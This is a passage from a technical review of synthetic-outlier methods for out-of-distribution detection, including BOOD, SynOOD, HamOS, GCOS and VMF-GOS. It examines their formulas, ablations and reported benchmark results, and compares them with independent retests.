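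Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a large $c$ "may force the feature to step into the ID region". As $c$ grows, their example pictures turn into another class or into something outside the training distribution. They also note that the classifier can be wrong about unfamiliar features, in which case BOOD's estimate of the boundary is wrong too. They don't report how many of the 100,000 pictures show a known class.

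Du and colleagues had already found that averaging the name embeddings of two classes usually produces in-distribution images, rather than blends or new concepts. BOOD instead starts from an image's own features and moves them along the gradient, so this finding may not apply to it. But the finding does show that a vector halfway between two classes doesn't necessarily produce an image halfway between them.

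The decoder adds further uncertainty because BOOD crosses its image classifier's boundary, but Stable Diffusion determines what the picture shows. Doorenbos and colleagues point out that Dream-OOD's training does not ensure that the classifier and Stable Diffusion agree, so an ID vector may decode into an outlier, or an outlier vector into an ID image. The same applies to BOOD, which trains its encoder with the same loss. NCIS, the method Doorenbos and colleagues propose, instead searches for the embeddings from which Stable Diffusion is most likely to reproduce each training image, and samples outliers around them.

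BOOD's ablations on CIFAR-100 are the best evidence on the question. The two rows with noise and with movement away from the class centre come from a separate comparison, which presumably started from the same boundary features:

| Starting features | Change before decoding | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary | none | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Random ID features | steps across the boundary | 44.26% | 89.79% |
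| Nearest the boundary | away from the class centre | 40.51% | 91.63% |
| Nearest the boundary | Gaussian noise | 18.99% | 95.04% |
| Nearest the boundary | steps across the boundary | 10.67% | 97.42% |

With unchanged features, the detector rated OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images in 92% of pairs. This would make sense if the decoded images mostly showed the training classes, since the network would then learn to treat those classes as outliers. The steps change the images enough to make them useful.

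However, they don't have to cross a class boundary. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, yet it still gives 21 of BOOD's 30 points of improvement over Dream-OOD. It's also unclear why the random ID features in the second row, which end up just past a boundary too, produce images that work far worse. Their longer path may take them to more unusual parts of the feature space, but the paper doesn't test this. The results support starting from features near a class boundary more clearly than crossing it.

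### SynOOD: editing the image itself

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a real ID image and edit its main subject away while keeping the setting. Their method, SynOOD, has five steps:

1. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, lists everything in the picture except the main subject. For a photograph of a panda, this might be bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing.
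2. Stable Diffusion 2 adds noise to the photograph and removes it again, with the list as its prompt. It can change any part of the picture.
3. A ResNet-50 classifier computes the energy of the result. Its gradient changes the added noise, and the editing starts again, three times in total. To save computation, SynOOD replaces the gradient through the denoising steps with a constant.
4. CLIP assigns each edited picture to the closest of about 11,000 negative labels, which are words for things outside the training classes.
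5. SynOOD trains a small layer on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, and separately adjusts the text features of about half the negative labels.

At test time, the score compares an image's similarity to the class names $\mathcal{Y}$ with its similarity to the negative labels $\mathcal{Y}^-$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

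This is the score of NegLabel, an earlier CLIP method and SynOOD's main baseline.

The loss that guides the editing has an unclear sign. With $g_i$ as the logits and $\tau$ as a temperature, the paper prints it as

$$L = m_{\text{out}} - \tau \log \sum_i e^{g_i(x)/\tau}$$

which is the energy plus a constant. Lowering this loss makes the picture look more familiar to the classifier, whereas Li and colleagues describe an edit that gradually removes the subject. The sign may be a mistake. It could also be right, if the prompt removes the subject and the gradient then pulls the picture back towards the ID data. In either case, the loss has no minimum at the boundary, so the pictures' closeness to it depends on stopping after three rounds.

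With ImageNet-1k as ID data, the same four kinds of OOD images and CLIP's ViT-B/16 network, the results were:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| AdaNeg | 18.92% | 96.66% |
| CSP | 17.51% | 95.76% |
| SynOOD | 14.27% | 97.01% |

The paper highlights the 11.1-point improvement over NegLabel, but the lead over CSP, another method with negative labels, is 3.2 points. The gain over NegLabel also varies by dataset. FPR95 fell from 35.59% to 12.12% on Places and from 43.56% to 22.94% on textures, but only from 20.53% to 20.46% on SUN, which, like Places, contains scenes.

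On the OpenOOD benchmark, SynOOD improved detection more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data, although one would expect near-boundary outliers to help most with near-OOD inputs. It lowered NegLabel's FPR95 from 25.73% to 17.11% on far-OOD data, but only from 74.74% to 71.68% on near-OOD data.

Editing photographs worked better than generating new pictures. When Li and colleagues generated pictures using the negative labels as prompts and trained CLIP in the same way, FPR95 was 21.93%, compared with 14.27% for edited photographs. They didn't test editing without the energy gradient, so the improvement may come from starting with a real photograph. Adding more pictures helped only up to about 50,000. Beyond that, training changed too many of the negative labels, and easy outliers became harder to detect.

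Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, also steer image generation directly. They criticise methods that perturb embeddings because a small change can alter an image drastically or not at all. GOOD starts with a class prompt and follows the gradient of either the energy or the k-NN distance at every denoising step. On ImageNet-100, its FPR95 was 17.68%, compared with 35.37% for BOOD and 33.89% for NCIS.

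Most of that lead comes from a new detection score. With the energy score, which Gao and colleagues describe as the comparable setting, GOOD had an FPR95 of 30.82%. The new score combines energy with k-NN distance, using weights that come from comparing the whole test set with ID data. A detector that scores one input at a time couldn't make that comparison.

### The cost of generating images

VOS and NPOS add almost no time to ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues report 8.2 hours for VOS and 8.4 for NPOS, compared with 26.8 for Dream-OOD. Dream-OOD spends 8.2 hours training the encoder, 10.1 generating images and 8.5 training the classifier. Generation takes about a third of a second per image, so it probably ran on several graphics cards in parallel.

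Liao and colleagues found that BOOD and Dream-OOD both took 16.7 hours, including 7.5 hours to generate the pictures. The search for boundary features took 0.1 hours. On CIFAR-100, the pictures take up about 11.7 GB for either method, but BOOD's feature vectors take up 7.32 MB, compared with 2.9 GB for Dream-OOD's. At four bytes per coordinate, 7.32 MB holds 2,500 vectors, or 5% of the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. BOOD must therefore make about 40 pictures from each vector, and pictures from the same vector differ only in the diffusion model's random noise.

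SynOOD needs 50,000 images, each edited three times with up to 20 denoising steps per round, or up to three million steps in total. Li and colleagues used two V100 graphics cards but give no generation time. GOOD used the fewest images, about 23,000, though each requires gradients during generation. All of these methods need the generator only for training. SynOOD adds less than 2 milliseconds per image at test time.

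### What the generators have already seen

Dream-OOD depends on Stable Diffusion's training data as well as the ID data and class names, which Du and colleagues present as its only requirements. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion captioned pictures scraped from the web. These almost certainly include plants, textures, rooms and landscapes like those in the test sets, and may include some of the test images themselves. BOOD uses the same version of Stable Diffusion, so it depends on the same training data.

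Of SynOOD's four pre-trained components, the ResNet-50 poses the least risk of leaking information about the OOD test sets, provided that it was trained only on ImageNet, the ID dataset. LLaVA, Stable Diffusion 2 and CLIP were all trained on large amounts of other data. The negative labels are a more direct route for leakage, because they come from WordNet, a dictionary database that contains many plant names, and one of the test sets consists of plants. NegLabel's FPR95 on that set was already 1.91% without SynOOD's generated images. The comparison with NegLabel, CSP and AdaNeg is still reasonably fair because they also build on CLIP and negative labels, but a comparison with VOS trained from scratch would not be.

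None of these papers tests how much the prior knowledge matters, for example by using a generator that has never seen the test classes. One result suggests that knowledge of other classes isn't enough. In Dream-OOD, images generated from the names of 900 additional ImageNet classes made worse outliers than those generated from its sampled vectors.

Other results show that the generator's training data limit how useful the outliers are. On the textures test set, Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD had FPR95 values between 45% and 54%, far above the 8.98% of NPOS, which needs no generator. Gao and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's training distribution, which makes it hard to generate pictures with texture-like features. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may do worse when the ID data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data. This could be the case for medical scans, for which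 a large pool of suitable real outliers is often unavailable too.

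## Sampling the space between classes (HamOS and later geometric methods, 2025–2026)

Other researchers kept sampling feature vectors, without an image generator, and looked for better places to sample them. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that because VOS and NPOS draw from Gaussians, their outliers stay close to ID features and resemble one another. Their method, HamOS, starts between two classes and moves outwards in several jumps, keeping a virtual outlier after each jump.

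The evidence for the complaint is mostly visual. In a two-dimensional projection of CIFAR-10 features, some VOS outliers lie inside the classes and the NPOS outliers form clumps, while the HamOS outliers are spread out. However, such projections distort distances. Li and Zhang also plot the outliers' detection scores, and those of HamOS cover the widest range. This shows that the HamOS outliers vary in distance from the ID data, but they could still all lie in the same direction.

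### From a midpoint to a batch of outliers

HamOS fine-tunes a trained classifier for 20 epochs. It leaves the classification layer in place and adds a small network that maps each feature vector to a point on the unit hypersphere, with 128 dimensions for CIFAR and 256 for ImageNet-1k. The outliers are points on this hypersphere. At each training step, HamOS does the following:

1. For each class, it finds the four classes with the closest centres.
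2. It starts a chain at the midpoint between the class and each of these neighbours. With class centres $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$, the midpoint is $b = (\mu_u+\mu_v)/\lVert\mu_u+\mu_v\rVert$.
3. Each chain runs for five rounds. A round proposes a new position, and HamOS either accepts it or stays where it is.
4. The positions from all rounds become the virtual outliers.

With ten classes this gives $10 \times 4 \times 5 = 200$ outliers per step, and with 100 classes it gives 2,000.

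To decide which positions are good, HamOS uses a quantity that Li and Zhang call OOD-ness, the average of the k-NN distances to the two classes:

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert\big)$$

Here $z_{u(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector of class $u$. For CIFAR, HamOS stores 1,000 vectors per class and uses $k=200$. For ImageNet-1k, it stores 100 per class and uses $k=100$, so the $k$-th nearest neighbour is the farthest stored vector of that class.

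OOD-ness, the measure the chain uses, is low in the gap and higher towards the outside, so the chain starts at a poor position. Li and Zhang intend this because they want outliers with many degrees of OOD-ness.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Markov chain is a sequence of random positions in which each depends only on the one before. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods design the chain so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability under a chosen density. The simplest version is a random walk, which proposes a small step in a random direction and then accepts or rejects it. A random walk explores slowly because it often doubles back.

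Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes longer, better-directed steps by imitating a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy $U(z) = -\log P(z)$, so positions with high OOD-ness are valleys. Each round gives the ball a random push, the momentum $q$, and follows its path for a while. The total energy is

$$H(z,q) = U(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2$$

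An exact simulation would keep $H$ constant, but a computer simulates the motion in finite steps, which introduces small errors. To correct for them, the method accepts the final position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$. A long enough chain then samples from a density proportional to $P$.

The outliers must stay on the hypersphere, so HamOS uses a spherical version. With step size $\epsilon$, a single "leapfrog" step changes the momentum, moves the position along a great circle and changes the momentum again:

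$$q \leftarrow q - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(I - zz^\top)\nabla U(z), \qquad z \leftarrow z\cos(\epsilon\lVert q\rVert) + \frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}\sin(\epsilon\lVert q\rVert)$$

The factor $I - zz^\top$ removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the sphere. The momentum turns with the position, so it stays tangent to the sphere. HamOS takes three such steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$ before each acceptance test.

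### One step of a chain

Suppose two very compact classes on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions have centres at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The chain starts at their midpoint on the sphere, (0.71, 0.71, 0). If the random push is (0.2, 0.2, 1), removing the part that points off the sphere leaves a momentum of (0, 0, 1). The example uses $\epsilon = 0.5$ so the step is easy to see.

At the midpoint the two classes push the ball equally hard in opposite directions, so the first change to the momentum is zero. The position then turns through 0.5 radians, or about 29°, and the second change speeds the ball up because it is now rolling downhill:

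| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.62, 0.62, 0.48) |
| OOD-ness $P$ | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Potential energy $U$ | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2$ | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Total energy $H$ | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The total energy fell slightly, so if the round ended here, the energy test would accept the new position.

### Rejecting points inside a class

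OOD-ness depends on only two classes, so a position that is far from both could lie in the middle of a third. HamOS therefore estimates how likely each position is under every class. It uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a hypersphere:

$$p(z) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu^\top z}$$

The density is highest in the direction $\mu$ and depends only on the angle to it. A larger concentration $\kappa$ makes the distribution narrower, and the constant $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. HamOS centres one such distribution, with $\kappa=2$, on each stored vector of a class and averages them.

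The test rejects the new position if the highest class estimate there is more than $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times the highest estimate at the midpoint. In the example, the factor $e^{2\mu^\top z}$ falls from 4.1 at the midpoint to 3.5 at the new position for both classes, so the position passes.

Li and Zhang do not make it entirely clear which estimate the test uses. The text refers to the densities themselves, but the symbol in the formula stands for densities divided by their sum over all classes. The divided version would have the same weakness as softmax confidence. With two classes, the midpoint has a 50% share for each. A position with cosines of −0.1 and −0.3 to the two centres is far from both classes, but its larger share is 60%, so the test would reject it using the divided densities and accept it using the undivided ones.

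### How far the chain travels

The three-dimensional example does not show how far each step moves the position in high dimensions. HamOS draws the momentum from a standard Gaussian, and in 128 dimensions its length is about 11.3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each leapfrog step rotates the position by 1.13 radians, or 65°, and the three steps of a round rotate it by about 194°.

If the code follows the printed settings, the first jump therefore lands almost exactly opposite the midpoint on the sphere. The second jump returns to within about 20° of the start, and the third crosses the sphere again. For ImageNet-1k, with 256 dimensions, a round covers about 274° and ends roughly at right angles to the start. Neither pattern looks like gradual exploration of the gap. Dividing the momentum by $\sqrt{128}$ would reduce a CIFAR round to about 17°, which fits the paper's description much better, so the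 code may rescale the momentum.

With the printed settings, OOD-ness would also barely influence the path, because the kinetic energy is about 63, while the potential energy in the example differs by less than 1 between the midpoint and the opposite side of the sphere. This would explain why almost every proposal is accepted, which Li and Zhang present as a sign of efficiency.

Running the chain for longer wouldn't keep the outliers in the gap either. On a 128-dimensional sphere, nearly all points are close to a right angle from any given direction. The target density there is less than twice the density at the midpoint, but the region is so much larger that nearly all of a converged chain's samples would fall in it and be hard to tell from random directions. Li and Zhang don't aim for convergence, so the outliers' positions depend mainly on the starting points and jump length.

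The gap between classes may not be the most important place to sample. Li and Zhang measured angles after training on CIFAR-10. With HamOS, the class centres were on average 86° apart, so a midpoint lies about 43° from its two centres, or less for neighbouring classes. The OOD test images were on average 78.7° from the nearest centre, compared with 70.5° for NPOS and 59.0° for CIDER, which trains without outliers. HamOS thus separated OOD images from the classes best, but those images were well outside the gaps.

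### Two formulas that look wrong

The gradient of the potential energy contains an error. Let $e_u$ and $e_v$ be vectors of length 1 that point from the two neighbours, $z_{u(k)}$ and $z_{v(k)}$, towards $z$. Differentiating $-\log P$ gives

$$\nabla U = -\frac{1}{2P}\,(e_u + e_v)$$

Li and Zhang print $-e^{-U}(e_u+e_v)$ instead. Since $e^{-U} = P$, their formula multiplies by $P$ where it should divide by $2P$. The direction is right, but the size is $2P^2$ times the correct value. The push is therefore too weak close to the classes and too strong far away, where it should fade. At $P = 1.4$, it is about four times too strong.

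The error in the printed gradient has mild consequences. In the traced step, the kinetic energy rises to 0.68 instead of 0.62, so the total energy ends at 0.82 and the chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 95%. Because the acceptance test uses the correct energy, a long chain would still sample from the intended density, but with more rejections.

The error in the outlier loss is more serious. For $M$ virtual outliers and $C$ classes, Li and Zhang minimise

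$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(z_i)$$

where $p_j(z_i)$ is a softmax over the similarities between the outlier and the class centres. They want to make each outlier unlikely to belong to any class. But the probabilities add up to one, so they can't all be small. The easiest way to lower $L$ is to make one probability large and the others tiny. With three classes, equal probabilities give a loss of −1.10, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give −2.03, so the formula rewards a confident wrong answer. It is exactly the outlier-exposure loss with the sign reversed.

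A virtual outlier has no corresponding image, so the loss presumably trains the network through the class centres, which move slightly with every batch of ID images. With the printed sign, training would pull the nearest classes towards an outlier and fill the gap, while the opposite sign would push them away. HamOS performs well, so the code probably uses the opposite sign. However, the loss has a weight of only 0.1 and the centres move by only 5% per update, so an effect in the wrong direction might be too small to notice in the results.

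### What the ablations show

Li and Zhang replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with four other samplers. One was a random walk, which served as the baseline, and the other three were related to the original method. MALA takes a single leapfrog step per round, RMHMC adapts the random momentum to the chain's recent positions, and mMALA does both. The gradient-based samplers did better than the random walk.

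The paper concludes that the OOD-ness estimate is the key component. The experiment doesn't test this, because all the samplers used the same estimate. A direct test would keep the sampler and replace the estimate with something else, such as a constant. If the jumps are as long as the printed settings imply, a constant might do nearly as well.

They also varied the rest of the system:

- **Detection score.** On CIFAR-100, HamOS was competitive with both the k-NN distance and the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 was 44.59% with the k-NN distance but 25.55% with Scale, a score that rescales the network's activations before computing the energy.
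- **Contrastive loss.** HamOS normally uses the loss of CIDER to keep the classes compact. Adding the outliers also lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 with two other contrastive losses, SimCLR and SupCon.
- **Synthesis time.** The cost was comparable to that of VOS and NPOS, and lower than that of NPOS on ImageNet-1k.

The results with different contrastive losses are the best evidence that the outliers themselves help. Changing the detection score after training lowered FPR95 by 19 points, so comparisons between methods can mislead if the methods use different scores.

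On harder tests, where the OOD images resembled the ID classes, HamOS did best with CIFAR-10 as ID data, but no method was consistently best with CIFAR-100.

### Moving where the data hardly vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that such near-OOD tests deserve more attention. A classifier of animal breeds is more likely to be given an unknown breed than a photograph of a texture, and more likely to mistake the unknown breed for a known one. Their method, GCOS, looks for outliers that are close to a class but differ from it in a way that its real members don't.

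GCOS finds these differences by principal component analysis, which describes the spread of a set of vectors by perpendicular directions and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. It keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. The directions with the largest variances, which together account for at least 90% of the total, count as "large" and the remaining ones as "small". GCOS starts at the class centre $\mu$ and moves along a small direction $v$:

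$$z_{\text{ood}} = \mu + \alpha v$$

The distance $\alpha$ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges how strange a new example is by comparing it with a calibration set of known examples. GCOS sets aside some ID data at the start of training and computes a strangeness score for each example, normally the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\big((z-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$$

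The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids division by zero. GCOS finds the distances at which the outlier's score equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores, and draws $\alpha$ uniformly between these distances. It chooses at random whether to move forwards or backwards along $v$.

Suppose a class has Gaussian features in two dimensions, with variance 4 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. The two percentiles of $S$ are 5.99 and 9.21. Along the second direction $S = \alpha^2/0.04$, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.49 and 0.61. An outlier placed there is closer to the centre than about three quarters of the class's own features. A method based on ordinary distance would treat it as typical of the class, but GCOS identifies it as unusual because the class varies little in that direction.

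### One extreme coordinate or many small ones

The same calculation gives a very different result in 512 dimensions, where the 95th percentile of $S$ for Gaussian features is about 566. A real feature vector reaches that score by deviating about one standard deviation in each direction. A GCOS outlier that moves along a single direction must lie $\sqrt{566}$, or about 24, standard deviations from the centre in that direction to reach the same score. It stays exactly at the centre in all other directions, so it doesn't resemble any real feature vector even though its score is borderline.

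A second version of GCOS moves along the average of all the small directions. If there are 400 of them with equal variances, the outlier deviates by only about 1.2 standard deviations in each. Deviations of that size are quite ordinary, so this version should give much harder outliers. However, principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign of a direction, since $v$ and $-v$ describe the same axis. The average therefore depends partly on arbitrary choices by the software.

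Both versions need reliable estimates of very small variances, but GCOS models each class separately, so it can't pool vectors across classes as VOS does. If a queue holds fewer vectors than there are dimensions, some directions have an estimated variance of zero. If the calibration data have no variance in such a direction either, the constant $\varepsilon$ alone determines the distance. The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate for a class with fewer than about 100 calibration examples.

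### The GCOS loss and its results

GCOS adds the following loss to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; S_L(z_{\text{id}}) - S_L(z_{\text{ood}}) + m\big)\big]$$

It is zero once the outlier's strangeness score exceeds that of the ID example by the margin $m$. The margin adapts to each batch and equals the difference between the 95th and 50th percentiles of the ID scores. In the standard version, the Mahalanobis distance places the outliers, but the loss uses an energy score instead:

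$$S_L(z) = \log\sum_i w_i\, e^{f_i(z)}$$

This formula seems to lack a minus sign. As printed, the score is high for familiar inputs, so the loss would train the network to give ID examples low logits and outliers high ones. Suppose all weights $w_i$ are 1 and the margin is 2. An ID example with logits (10, 2, 1) has a score of 10, and an outlier with logits (7, −1, −2) has a score of 7. The scores differ by 3 in the right direction, which is more than the margin, yet the printed loss is $10 - 7 + 2 = 5$. With a minus sign it would be zero. Karzanov and Detyniecki detect OOD inputs by their high energy, which works only with the minus sign.

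The GCOS paper reports that its method outperforms earlier ones on near-OOD benchmarks when all of them use the energy score. Since GCOS changes both the outliers and the loss, this result doesn't by itself show that the improvement comes from using low-variance directions. The paper also evaluates the GCOS outliers with the VOS loss, which is a fairer way to compare the two kinds of synthesis.

Besides placing outliers, conformal prediction can turn a strangeness score into a p-value at test time. If 9 of 999 calibration images are at least as strange as a new image, its p-value is $(9+1)/(999+1)$, or 1%. Rejecting every image with a p-value of 5% or less rejects at most 5% of familiar images on average. This guarantee requires calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Training on outliers derived from the calibration data breaks this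 condition, so GCOS keeps a second calibration set for testing.

Karzanov and Detyniecki describe this part as exploratory, with promising preliminary results on coloured digits and retinal scans. They also point out its main limit, which is that the guarantee covers false alarms on familiar images but not how many unfamiliar ones the detector will catch.

### A ring around every class, including rare ones

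When a class has few training images, the network learns it poorly, so its members look much like unfamiliar inputs. Earlier methods for such "long-tailed" data usually train on real outliers from large web collections. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with virtual outliers in a thin ring around each class.

They model each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution with centre $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$. If $t = \mu^\top z$ is the cosine between a feature vector and the centre, then for large $\kappa$ the quantity

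$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. The reason is that a narrow distribution on a sphere looks like a Gaussian on the flat surface that touches the sphere at $\mu$. The method draws $\xi$ uniformly between two and three standard deviations above its mean, converts it to $t = 1 - \xi/(2\kappa)$ and builds the outlier

$$z = t\mu + \sqrt{1-t^2}\; v_\perp$$

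where $v_\perp$ is a random direction perpendicular to the centre.

In 128 dimensions, $\xi$ has a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of about 16, so the ring covers values from 159 to 175. For a compact class with $\kappa = 500$, a typical member lies about 29° from the centre and the ring lies between 33° and 34°. As with VOS, the outliers are only slightly farther out than ordinary features, but the ring sets their distance directly, without drawing and rejecting samples.

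The formula works only for compact classes. With $\kappa = 100$, a typical member has a cosine of about 0.55 to the centre, but the approximation predicts 0.37. As a result, the ring lies at cosines between 0.13 and 0.21, six to eight standard deviations from typical members instead of two to three. Below a $\kappa$ of about 44, the formula can give a cosine less than −1, which is impossible.

The ring also places hardly any outliers near the midpoints between classes, where HamOS starts, because a random perpendicular direction in 128 dimensions almost never points towards a particular neighbouring class.

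### Do equal numbers help rare classes?

VMF-GOS makes the same number of outliers for every class, so that rare classes also get a well-defined boundary. Peng and colleagues tested it on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The rarest class in the CIFAR-100 version has five images.

Equal numbers don't help if the ring is in the wrong place, and five vectors give a poor estimate of a class's centre in 128 dimensions. If the true concentration $\kappa$ is 100, the average of five independent members points about 34° away from the centre. The usual estimate of $\kappa$ is then too high, at about 150, because five vectors are always fairly close to their own average. The ring would surround these five images more than the class they represent. Data augmentation adds vectors, but they come from the same five images.

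The main loss is contrastive and compares each image with all classes and with the virtual outliers. It divides the outlier term by the frequency of the image's class, so the term counts 100 times as much for the rarest class as for the most common one. Peng and colleagues intend this to stop the boundaries of rare classes from expanding. The weighting could also do harm, because an outlier that falls inside a rare class by mistake gets the same large weight.

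The similarity between an image $z$ of class $y$ and class $j$ contains another apparent misprint. Averaging $e^{z^\top x/\tau}$ over the members $x$ of class $j$, where $\tau$ is a temperature, gives $Z_d(\kappa_j)/Z_d(\tilde\kappa_j)$ with $\tilde\kappa_j = \lVert\kappa_j\mu_j + z/\tau\rVert$. Comparing class $j$ with class $y$, and weighting both by their frequencies $\pi$, gives

$$\Psi(z,j) = \frac{\pi_j\, Z_d(\kappa_j)\, Z_d(\tilde\kappa_y)}{\pi_y\, Z_d(\kappa_y)\, Z_d(\tilde\kappa_j)}$$

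The printed version has $Z_d(\kappa_j)$ in the denominator instead of $Z_d(\kappa_y)$, so the factor cancels. The two versions agree only when classes $j$ and $y$ are equally compact, which is unlikely when one has 100 times as many images as the other.

VMF-GOS also trains with the logistic energy loss from VOS and a loss that adjusts the classifier for different class frequencies. At test time it uses ODIN, an older technique that slightly changes an image's pixels to raise the classifier's confidence before computing the score.

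Peng and colleagues tested VMF-GOS on OOD datasets of textures, house numbers, Tiny ImageNet and two collections of scenes, and also tested each CIFAR dataset against the other. They report that it outperforms methods that train on real web images, which would be notable because real outliers usually work better than virtual ones. But the comparison is between complete systems, and the frequency adjustment and ODIN could improve a detector without any virtual outliers. The lead therefore doesn't mean that the ring makes better outliers than real photographs do.

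## How the methods compare when others test them

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of each method. Later papers retested POEM, VOS and NPOS as baselines for their own methods, and the numbers often changed a lot. For example, POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 2.54% in the original paper and 17.81% in a retest. The researchers who run these retests aren't neutral either, since a weak baseline makes their own method look better.

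### POEM and VOS after a short fine-tuning

The higher figure comes from *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, the paper that introduced DivOE. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs, because they think people more often add OOD detection to an existing model than train a new one. The real outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from the much larger ImageNet-21K for ImageNet:

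| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | none | 32.82% | 91.99% | 71.93% | 71.44% |
| ODIN | none | 32.84% | 90.67% | 63.29% | 67.61% |
| VOS | virtual | 34.30% | 91.27% | 70.87% | 74.00% |
| Outlier exposure | random | 13.76% | 97.53% | 27.67% | 61.94% |
| Energy loss | random | 18.15% | 90.90% | 27.86% | 66.94% |
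| NTOM | greedy | 17.76% | 91.08% | 27.58% | 66.32% |
| POEM | posterior draw | 17.81% | 90.96% | 26.50% | 67.81% |
| DivOE | half altered | 11.66% | 97.82% | 24.80% | 60.12% |

POEM did worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Its worse results come mostly from its loss, which differs from the one outlier exposure uses. When both used the same energy loss, POEM's mining lowered FPR95 relative to choosing outliers at random by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 (less than the spread over repeated runs) and by 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and raised it by 0.9 on ImageNet.

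That is surprising, because Liu and colleagues found the energy loss much better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, at 3.3% against 8.5%. They also fine-tuned a WideResNet, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the reversal. The auxiliary images differed, and the energy margins may have needed retuning for the new images.

The energy loss has another weakness in this set-up, which shows in the AUROC column. On CIFAR-10, POEM accepts about half as many OOD images as the plain energy score does, yet its AUROC is a point lower. This is possible only if the OOD images that POEM still accepts have very high scores. Together, the two metrics imply that such an image outscores between 28% and 51% of ID images on average, compared with at most 18% for outlier exposure. A stricter threshold would therefore remove POEM's remaining errors only by rejecting many ID images too. The mining isn't the cause,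 since NTOM and random outliers give nearly the same AUROC as POEM.

On ImageNet, POEM did no better than ODIN, which needs no outliers. POEM may even have had an advantage, because the fine-tuned methods started with a better classifier. The network fine-tuned with POEM classified 74.2% of ID images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the network that ODIN used.

VOS was barely better than the energy score on CIFAR-100 and worse on the other two datasets. The paper reports a spread of ±0.00 for VOS's FPR95 on CIFAR-100, which is hard to believe for a method that samples random outliers.

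### VOS and NPOS in the HamOS tests

Li and Zhang also fine-tuned existing networks, for 20 epochs, but without any real outliers. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. PALM in the table below extends CIDER by giving each class several prototypes instead of one. All values are FPR95:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 41.85 ± 13.78% | 60.86 ± 1.87% | – |
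| k-NN distance | 22.86 ± 1.12% | 56.96 ± 2.96% | – |
| VOS | 42.37 ± 21.13% | 58.55 ± 1.53% | 45.96% |
| NPOS | 14.39 ± 0.87% | 51.41 ± 1.88% | 50.41% |
| CIDER | 16.28 ± 0.68% | 49.64 ± 1.80% | 46.31% |
| PALM | 32.25 ± 4.14% | 55.13 ± 0.97% | 45.62% |
| HamOS | 10.48 ± 0.76% | 46.68 ± 1.44% | 44.59% |

On CIFAR-10, VOS did far worse on average than the k-NN distance on an ordinary network. However, the standard deviation for VOS was 21 points, so a typical run may be far from the average. The plain energy score was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that the instability was present before VOS added any outliers.

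The HamOS paper advertises a 27.17% improvement on CIFAR-10, which is a relative reduction from 14.39% for NPOS to 10.48%, or 3.9 percentage points. The advertised 5.96% on CIFAR-100 is a reduction of 3.0 points compared with CIDER. The advertised 2.98% on ImageNet-1K is a reduction of 1.4 points compared with VOS, but the closest competitor was PALM, which HamOS beat by only 1.0 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for the ImageNet-1K results.

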